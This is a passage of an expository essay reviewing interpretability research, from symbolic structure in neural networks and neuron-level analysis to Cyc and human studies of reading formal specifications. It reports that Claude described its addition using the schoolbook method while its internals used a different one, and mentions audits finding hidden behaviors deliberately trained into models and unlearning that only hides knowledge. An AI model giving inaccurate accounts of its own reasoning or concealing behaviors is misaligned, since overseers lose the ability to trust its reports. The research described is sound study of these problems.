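Smolensky and three colleagues have now tested whether networks acquire this structure without anyone designing it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a method called DISCOVER. An earlier study, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*, had applied the same idea to recurrent networks, which read text one item at a time. One of the simpler experiments used a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its first half converts the list into a single vector (a list of numbers), and its second half writes the answer from that vector. DISCOVER then has three steps:

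1. The researchers guess which items and roles the vector contains. For example, the items might be letters and the roles their positions counted from both ends of the list.
2. They train the equation for E, adjusting its items, roles, W and c until its output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They give the equation new lists, feed its output to the second half of the network, and check whether the answers are still right.

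McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network. The equation with positions counted from both ends gave the right answer for at least 99.98% of lists in every copy. An equation that gave all letters the same role did very badly. Another, which defined each letter's role by its two neighbors, did worse than the successful equation despite having 729 roles instead of 21, so the successful equation's accuracy didn't come from having more numbers to adjust. Across four network designs and three tasks, the equation with positions counted from both ends averaged at least 97.3%.

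McCoy and colleagues then examined seven open language models and studied one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, in detail. They gave it arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs to trace without executing them, and three kinds of sentence to rewrite. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with vectors computed from an equation, leaving only the vectors for the prompt's fixed wording unchanged. GPT-OSS did almost as well as before, with the largest drop, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

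In the best equations, each word had roles specific to the task, such as "subject noun", and its vector encoded that word and everything before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would also contain "spy", marked as the subject.

This is strong evidence that the equation keeps the information GPT-OSS needs for these tasks, but weaker evidence that GPT-OSS works exactly this way. The score counts correct answers, not answers that match the model's own. GPT-OSS normally gets only 76% of the syllogisms right, and a similar score with the equation doesn't show that the model still makes the same mistakes. The equation may also have more structure than the network. For instance, an equation that counts positions from both ends can imitate a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were testing whether any equation of this type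 fits, not which is simplest.

The equation also describes the problem the model has just read, not the knowledge the model uses to solve it. For −2 + 3 × −4, the equation can record that 3 is one of the numbers to multiply, but GPT-OSS still has to use its own weights to produce the answer. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

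### Editing one part of a representation

Because the equation is a sum, researchers can subtract one part and add another. McCoy and colleagues took the problem −2 + 3 × −4, whose answer is −14, and removed the contribution of "3" from the model's own vectors. They then added the contribution that the equation predicted for "8" in the same role. GPT-OSS should then answer −34, as if the problem were −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

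They could also move a word without changing it. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite" so that it described the economists. When they then asked GPT-OSS to put the sentence in the present tense, it wrote about polite economists. This worked for 98% of adjectives and 89.2% of longer phrases such as "near the famous runner". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

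These edits are better evidence than replacing everything at once, because they show that separate parts of the structure affect the answer in the ways the equation predicts. Another experiment checked whether the edits only changed word order. Edits usually worked when they respected the sentence's structure and usually failed when they respected only word order. Moving a word also required changes to the vectors of other words, so the model's record of which word belongs with which is spread across the sentence.

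Fodor and Pylyshyn had worried that a network might use unrelated units for "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient". McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving certain combinations out of the equation's training data, such as the letter C in third place. If the network used a separate unit for every combination, the equation would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. For a list with three unfamiliar combinations, it could at best match the three leftover letters to the three leftover places at random, which would be right one time in six (1/3!). The equation did much better than chance for nearly all the networks. GPT-OSS's arithmetic was one of the exceptions.

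The networks therefore seem to reuse the same parts in different combinations, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must. But a network may still fail on combinations missing from its training data. In earlier research, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might build composed representations only for the combinations in its training data.

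They conclude that networks are approximately symbolic, which has been Smolensky's position since 1988. One of their reasons is that the edits worked only 90% of the time. But some failures may come from errors in the equation rather than imprecision in the network.

Their other reason comes from a separate network that they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the language model's vector for the period at its end. It perfectly reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's actual vectors in a middle layer, and 96% from the equation's imitations of those vectors, although it had never trained on the imitations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that the equation supplies a clean one. The equation has an advantage because it starts from the sentence itself and can restore words that the model's vector had partly lost.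 Still, the separate network could hardly have benefited from the imitations unless it had already learned to rely on that structure.

### Attention heads as Python programs

Transformers draw on earlier words through components called attention heads. For each word, a head computes how much weight to give that word and each word before it. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to replace those computations with short programs that people can read. For each head, they showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of the strongest weights. It then wrote a Python function to predict them from the text alone and revised it once. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four older or smaller models, cost about $150 in total.

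They scored each program by its overlap with the head:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights ÷ sum of the larger weights

If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the smaller values for each word add up to 0.8 and the larger values to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. A program written for one head often fitted a different head better, so Hayes and colleagues matched each head with the best-fitting program in the collection. The average overlap was roughly 60% to 80% in three of the models and lower in BERT, which also uses later words.

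They then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the lowest average rise in perplexity they report is 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and equals e^L, where L is the average prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, and a 16% rise would make that 11.6. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, Hayes and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy until they had replaced more than 30% to 40% of the heads.

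Many of those heads may have contributed little. When Hayes and colleagues deleted the heads instead of replacing them, GPT-2's scores on the questions barely changed until about half the heads were gone, and TinyLlama's barely changed until about a third were. Many heads attend mainly to the first word of any text, a pattern that is easy to describe in Python and often unimportant. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and small losses could go unnoticed.

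The perplexity results are stronger evidence for the programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them, whatever share of the heads was replaced. In TinyLlama, there was no difference for the first quarter of the heads. When Hayes and colleagues used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% with only 5% to 10% of the heads replaced. The right programs must therefore capture something that the models use.

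But a program specifies only which words a head attends to. The head's other weights, which the program leaves unchanged, determine what information it takes from those words and passes on. If a program shows that a head attends to the previous noun, readers learn how the model moves information, but not what it stores about pins and carrots.

Programs can also produce weights. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognizing handwritten digits, without any automatic fitting. Claude began with line detectors and hand-drawn templates of each digit, and improved them over 50 attempts by looking at which digits the network confused. Three such networks got between 88% and 91% of test images right. Ordinary training reaches about the same accuracy in its first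 50 small updates, so this isn't a practical way to build a digit reader. But each weight comes from code with a stated purpose, which suggests that trained networks are hard to read because nobody wrote down what each weight is for, not merely because they consist of weights.

### Whether individual neurons have readable jobs

The most obvious parts to examine are the neurons, the single units inside a network's layers. Many researchers had given up on them because one neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this can happen when each concept is rare in the training data,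 because two concepts that share a neuron will rarely appear together.

If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can read them. They usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. However, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a post on Stanford University's website, the features are not uniquely determined even when the second network reproduces the activity perfectly, so it is unclear which are the "true" ones. Using fewer features at a time also makes them look easier to understand but makes the description less faithful.

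In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped publish some of the original evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he and others misread. In his view, most neurons that seem to have several functions have one function that has branched out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

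He counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "neuron poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of these poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, by its most generous measure.

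The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A strict judge might count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two jobs, while a lenient one would see a single job that grew. The figure also depends on whether the judge counts a neuron's weak responses or only its strongest ones. Cammarata says all this and describes the figure as a rough indication, which he kept because early readers wanted a number.

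Three weeks later, his colleagues published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't directly test the 90% figure. This model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the responses from the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest, although some had several unrelated ones.

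Researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron's values with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The descriptions helped agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion pieces of text.

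The repair result is the most convincing because it tests whether a description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, since random passages are easy to rule out. For example, a neuron might respond to 100 of 100,000 passages. If predictions from its description were wrong 5% of the time, both for passages that activate the neuron and for those that don't, the description would correctly flag 95 of the 100 but would also flag 4,995 others.

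### The objections to "already clean"

Some leading researchers were unpersuaded by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. All three responded before the companion paper came out.

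Potts's criticism that the claim is a hunch applies better to the 90% estimate, which comes from preliminary audits, than to the later measurements. Hilton's figure seems to contradict Cammarata's, but the two may have counted different things. A researcher can identify the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says some readers have taken his claims too far.

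Combinations look more daunting in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study asked how many neurons a model has to keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) if its prediction error may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needs rose about twentyfold. The number rose in the other three families too:

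| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person would need 33 days without a break to read descriptions of the 286,000 neurons behind one token, at ten seconds each. AI agents can read much faster, and any single answer may depend mostly on a small fraction of those neurons. Even so, a falling percentage doesn't help an inspector much if the number of parts to understand keeps growing.

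The study also found that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps a larger share of active neurons when it covers more of the model. They had left one always-active group of neurons alone, and counting that group raises the share from about 8% to about 18%. A different way of choosing neurons would lower it to 12%. These results don't test whether 90% of neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

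In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic approached the same dispute by studying neurons' effects on the model's output instead of the inputs that activate them. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

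All of this work depends on models whose weights are public. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire research but regretted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. He thought it reasonable to expect that at least some of it would.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

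It is hard to trace how a model reaches an answer, but Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows why asking the model can be misleading. The researchers used a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace which internal features influenced which others when the model added 36 and 59. They then suppressed some of those features in the real model to check that its answers changed as expected.

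They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other looked up its last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they determine the answer. If the estimate puts the total somewhere from 88 to 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as schools teach. That method is correct, but the researchers had found that Claude used a different one. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had separately learned to add by being trained to predict the right answers. In Smith's terms, people could read the explanation, but it played no role in producing the sum.

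Claude gave that explanation after its answer. Even the reasoning a model writes before it answers is now only a partial record of how it works, because leading models can solve many hard problems without writing out the steps.

### Finding a fact without finding them all

The experiments on neurons come closest to Minsky's concern because some of them examine stored facts, not just how a model represents the sentence in front of it. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across neurons but can still be read. If the same holds for pins and carrots, no single neuron will represent the fact that a pin makes a hole in a carrot, but an inspector who traced the answer might find that neurons for sharp objects, piercing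 and vegetables contributed to it.

This is much more than Minsky's description of a network would lead one to expect, but the inspection still starts from a question that somebody has thought to ask. Tracing a model's answers about carrots won't reveal a false belief about sponges. Even for chosen questions, the tracing often fails. Researchers in Anthropic's 2025 study said their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. McCoy and colleagues needed more than 3,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips to study one medium-sized model on six narrow tasks, and they had to supply the roles themselves.

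Showing that a model doesn't know something is also hard. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous material, such as methods of cyberattack, and then confirm that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined public models treated this way. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge, not removed it. Test scores wouldn't reveal this, so inspection is clearly useful here, and neurons helped show how the methods worked. But an inspector who finds no trace of the knowledge still can't be sure it is gone, since it may be stored in a form the inspection wasn't designed to detect.

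Partial inspection has other uses too. In the same study, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did so better than keyword searches, although usually less well than programs trained on labeled examples. None of these uses requires a complete list of what the model knows, but guaranteeing that a model has no hidden behaviors would require a complete or nearly complete one.

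Minsky was thinking mainly of access by other parts of the same machine, and the evidence against him is stronger there. When McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, the rest of GPT-OSS used the new arrangement without retraining. Later parts of the network can evidently use the structure that earlier parts build. Access is harder for people, because they have to guess what the structure is before they can look for it.

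### Several representations in one trained network

Minsky expected engineers to put several representations into one system and connect them. The addition study suggests that training can do some of this. Claude represented the same total both as an approximate quantity, which is useful for judging size, and as an exact last digit, which it got from something like a memorized table. It needed both to get the answer, and nobody had designed the two paths or specified how to combine them.

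McCoy and colleagues' small networks also learned different representations for different tasks. Networks trained to copy or reverse a list recorded each letter's position. When networks of the same designs were trained to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original positions irrelevant, an equation that left out position fitted their representations well. But these were separate networks, each trained for one task.

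GPT-OSS is a better test, since it is one network that handles arithmetic, code and English. Different roles fitted each best, such as "subject noun" for sentences and "second letter in the list called x" for code. But McCoy and colleagues chose those roles and fitted a separate equation for every task and layer. Their results are compatible with either several distinct systems of representation or a single general system that looks different on different tasks.

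Even if the representations are distinct, these experiments found nothing like the managers that Minsky wanted to switch between them. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, which may explain why damaging a few neurons seldom stops a model from recalling a fact. Having several paths gives some protection when one is missing. Minsky's managers would also have to handle a path that works normally but gives the wrong answer, and none of these experiments tested whether a network can detect that.

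Symbols that emerge in training also lack the guarantees of symbols that people build in. An ordinary addition program follows the same rules for every pair of numbers, and people can prove that it does. Claude's two paths gave the right total for 36 and 59, but if its estimate for some other sum is off by ten, the answer will be wrong even though the last digit looks right. Tracing these paths showed how the model adds, but researchers would still have to check a total independently to be sure of it.

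## Whether people can read and check symbolic knowledge

Researchers who look inside a trained network have to guess what structure it contains before they can search for it. They don't have to guess with Cyc, the largest hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge, because people wrote or checked its assertions one by one in a formal language with recognizable names for concepts. If writing knowledge down explicitly makes it easy to inspect, Cyc should be among the easiest AI systems to inspect.

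### Four decades of Cyc

Doug Lenat started the project in 1984. According to Davis and Marcus, he planned to spend ten years encoding the contents of 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. His team seems to have quietly dropped the 400 articles early on, but it kept adding knowledge for four decades.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how the team chose what to add. Specialists read random passages and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" means the horse's, and that it would mean the barn's if "head" were replaced with "roof". A specialist would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the broadest version that is still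 usually true, such as "animals have heads".

Broad rules save people from writing many separate facts. One rule in Cyc states that two kinds of living thing have no members in common unless one is a subtype of the other. For 10,000 kinds, that rule covers nearly 50 million pairs, including moose and mice.

OpenCyc 4.0, a public version of Cyc released in June 2012, contained 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts, most of them about which categories belong to which. A version for researchers had 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. Several organizations had evaluated Cyc privately, but none had published its results by 2015, so Davis and Marcus could not tell that year how much common sense Cyc contained, or how much of its content served special purposes such as medical records.

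Outside researchers who tried to use Cyc had trouble navigating it. Cyc divides its knowledge into "microtheories", which are contexts in which certain assertions hold. For example, a query about Jedi can return several names in the *Star Wars* microtheory but none for the real world. Davis and Marcus quote a 2010 report by three researchers who found more than 20,000 microtheories, nested up to 50 levels deep in some subjects. Some were almost empty, many of the links between them were redundant, and the microtheories did not all represent knowledge in the same way. A reader who understood a single assertion might still have to trace dozens of levels to find out where it applied.

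Lenat and Marcus put the number of named contexts in Cyc at about 10,000 in 2023. They explain that Cyc keeps the number down by using functions to build other contexts when it needs them. A reader then has to work out what those functions produce.

Cyc never became widely used, though a company called Lucid tried to sell it more broadly in 2016. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, in which doctors would get a chain of logical reasoning for each choice. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) estimates that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach about 30 million assertions, and concludes that it failed to produce the general intelligence Lenat had promised. Liu adds that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks and that OpenCyc eventually shut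 down.

Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, judges Cyc more kindly. He told Stanford Magazine, for *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, that techniques rooted in Cyc have touched most people's lives. Cycorp's web page *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* now advertises software for hospital tasks such as billing and staffing. Cycorp promises continuous "auditability" and claims more than 200 hospitals as users, but that figure doesn't show whether hospital staff read the audit trail or catch errors with it.

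Much of Cyc has also stayed private. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this as a possible reason for Cyc's small influence on AI research. It also limits inspection. Outsiders can download the weights of many neural networks but not the full Cyc, so in practice they can run more experiments on the networks, even though Cyc would be easier to read.

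### The case for traceable reasons

Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy system should be able to explain any answer, and that a user who keeps asking "Why?" should eventually reach basic facts with known sources. They say Cyc does this. In their example, someone watches their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. The argument uses six premises:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
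2. People love their children.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People who see an event know who did what.
5. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
6. Happy people smile.

The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the parent loves the daughter, and premises 3 and 4 imply that the parent knows she has accomplished something significant. Premise 5 then implies that the parent is happy, and premise 6 that the parent is smiling, which contradicts the assumption. A user who doubts the answer can point to a particular premise, perhaps the last, and say what is wrong with it, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

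Lenat and Marcus call this an argument rather than a proof, because each premise is only usually true. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). They write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If an argument had a hundred independent premises that each held 99% of the time, all of them would hold about 37% of the time. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but a reader who found every line plausible could easily trust the whole argument too much.

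Cyc partly compensates by collecting arguments on both sides. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, one argument is that he speaks Spanish at home, because most Spaniards do. Another is that he speaks Basque, on the premise that most people in Vitoria do. Cyc ranks the second higher because it is more specific. A user can see both arguments and disagree with the choice.

Explicit knowledge is also easier to correct. Cyc's editors can add an exception for one person or a whole category, and a software tool warns them when a new assertion seems to contradict an old one. But they can't read everything that follows from a change. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's contents could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. The rule about kinds of living things takes only a few seconds to read, but editing it might affect millions of pairs.

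Traces are most useful when they lead to a test. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for chains of causes that might link a genetic mutation to a patient's disease. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check against patient records. The check matters because a program that searches for explanations may find a plausible one even for a coincidence.

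Cyc's history also supports Minsky's argument for several representations, at least among symbolic ones. Lenat and Marcus describe the team's early reliance on a single language as a "trap". The language could express nearly anything, but general reasoning in it was far too slow. The team therefore stored the same knowledge in several forms, each with its own fast reasoning program. By 2023 Cyc had more than 1,100 of these programs. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The general theorem prover was meant to be the last resort, but the team switched it off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

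This made Cyc faster, but it also meant that users had to trust more code. Lenat and Marcus don't mention any equivalent of Lean's kernel in Cyc, so an error in any of the 1,100 programs could apparently produce a faulty step in a clearly written trace.

They also give no evidence that people who read such traces catch more mistakes. One of their anecdotes suggests that reading formal language is hard even for experts. They asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed the Cyc team, who briefly thought it might be close to correct. On closer reading, they found that the translation left out "you" and described the date, rather than a person, as touching the object.

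### Judging a robot's instructions

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, directly tested how well people read formal statements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for specifying what must be true and when. In STL, F[0,20] means "at some moment from 0 to 20", and G[0,20] means "at every moment from 0 to 20". Researchers often use such formulas to specify what a robot should do, and many say people can read them.

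The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 specifications from a set of 60. For each one, they decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win. If they answered no, they said whether no plan could satisfy the specification or whether some plan that satisfied it would let blue lose. Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and they earned more money for more correct answers.

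A made-up specification shows why this is hard:

```
F[0,20](blue at flag) ∧ F[0,20](blue at home) ∧ G[0,20](blue not near red)
```

The formula requires blue to be at the flag at some moment, at home at some moment, and never near red. If blue starts at home, it meets the second condition at moment 0. It can then satisfy the formula by walking to the flag and staying there, while avoiding red, without winning the game. Many readers will instead imagine a robot that fetches the flag and returns.

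Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned toward that answer. More than half of their answers were correct for valid specifications, but fewer than half were for specifications that allowed blue to lose. In a robot safety check, approving a bad specification is more dangerous than rejecting a good one.

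Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their errors. The specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and the rules for a useful robot would usually be longer.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who knew the subject well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, though 13 people are too few to reveal a small difference in confidence. All the participants were also new to this task, and experts in formal methods don't necessarily practice checking specifications by hand, so Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate of how people would do with real robots.

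Training seems to help people read notation more than it helps them work out what the notation implies. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students taking a course on Z, a specification language, interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79%, and incomplete operations 63%.

A program could answer the capture-the-flag questions without any of these difficulties. On a small grid with a fixed time limit, it could search all the plans for one that satisfies the formula but doesn't win. A formula that most readers misjudge may therefore be easy for a machine to check.

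### When people could see the formula

Even very simple explicit knowledge can fail to help readers catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied a statistical model that predicted the prices of New York apartments. Its simpler version had this form:

price = base amount + $350,000 × bathrooms + rate × square feet

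The researchers ran four randomized experiments with 3,800 people in total. Some participants saw the formula and its numbers, while others saw only the predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They were no more likely than the other participants to follow those predictions for ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

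The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would catch a serious mistake. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced the apartment much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the national median. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

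This is probably because the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap essentially disappeared for them. People with the formula also did better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model.

These participants were members of the public recruited online, and they saw a regression formula rather than a logical theory. The strongest result also depends on one very unusual apartment. Still, seeing the formula helped participants predict what the model would do but did not help them notice when it was wrong, although people often treat these two abilities as one.

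People find longer explicit models harder to follow, even when they only have to predict the output. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, which is consistent with Minsky's point that an exact formula can be too long to understand.

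### How often researchers test explanations on people

Researchers still often present readability as an advantage of hybrid systems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call these systems the most promising path for applications that need explainability and trustworthiness. But a systematic review by Colelough and Regli (2025) found that neurosymbolic research had concentrated on learning and inference, with significant gaps in explainability and trustworthiness.

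Even a paper that addresses explainability may produce rules without showing them to anyone. Siu and colleagues reviewed papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone except its authors, and three cited social science research to support it.

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a larger and more recent review, examined 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, that used symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. It similarly reports that "human-subject studies are scarce". Its introduction nevertheless states that symbolic explanations align more closely with human reasoning, a claim that would need such studies to support it. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) likewise finds many claims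 that hybrids are trustworthy but no set of experiments that covers everything trust requires.

Stan and colleagues make a better case for using symbols as records. American lenders, for example, have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If a bank's reason is "debts exceed 40% of income", an applicant can show that the bank has the wrong income figure without understanding its software. Checking one reason is far easier than judging everything a set of rules permits. But the check is useful only if the stated reason determined the decision, which is easier to ensure when the program applies an explicit rule than when another program estimates a network's reasons afterward.

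### Using programs to help readers

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call a hybrid system interpretable only if its symbolic reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in its neural and symbolic parts. Even then, they note, a trace of the reasoning shows only how the symbols led to the answer, not how the network arrived at the symbols.

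A program can check formulas with thousands of terms without knowing what any of them refer to. Marra and colleagues describe "shields", which compare an agent's proposed actions with a formal rule and block those that would break it. A shield can do this at every step without human supervision. But someone must first check that the rule expresses what people want, and the shield's guarantee also depends on assumptions about how accurately the agent perceives its surroundings.

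Mechanical checking can also stall, as Cyc's theorem prover did. Marra and colleagues point out that computing exact probabilities in a hybrid system can be intractable, so designers may have to accept approximations.

Programs can also help people read specifications. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what a specification allows, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. For the made-up formula above, a program could show blue walking to the flag and standing there until time ran out. Most people would see the problem immediately. The note about the unusual apartment helped in a similar way, by directing attention to a case where the formula was likely to fail.

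A language model could translate formulas into English, but the translation might be wrong, and the results for the English format give little reason to expect it to help much on its own. It would probably be more useful for the model to look for counterexamples, as one of the AI reviewers did when searching for loopholes in the OpenFrontiers statements. A program can confirm that a plan the model proposes satisfies the formula, so the reader doesn't have to trust the model and only has to decide whether the plan is acceptable.

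If the model finds no counterexample, one may still exist. An exhaustive search can determine whether one does in a small game, but only if someone has given the program a formal definition of winning. People have to read and check that definition too, although it will often be shorter than the specification.
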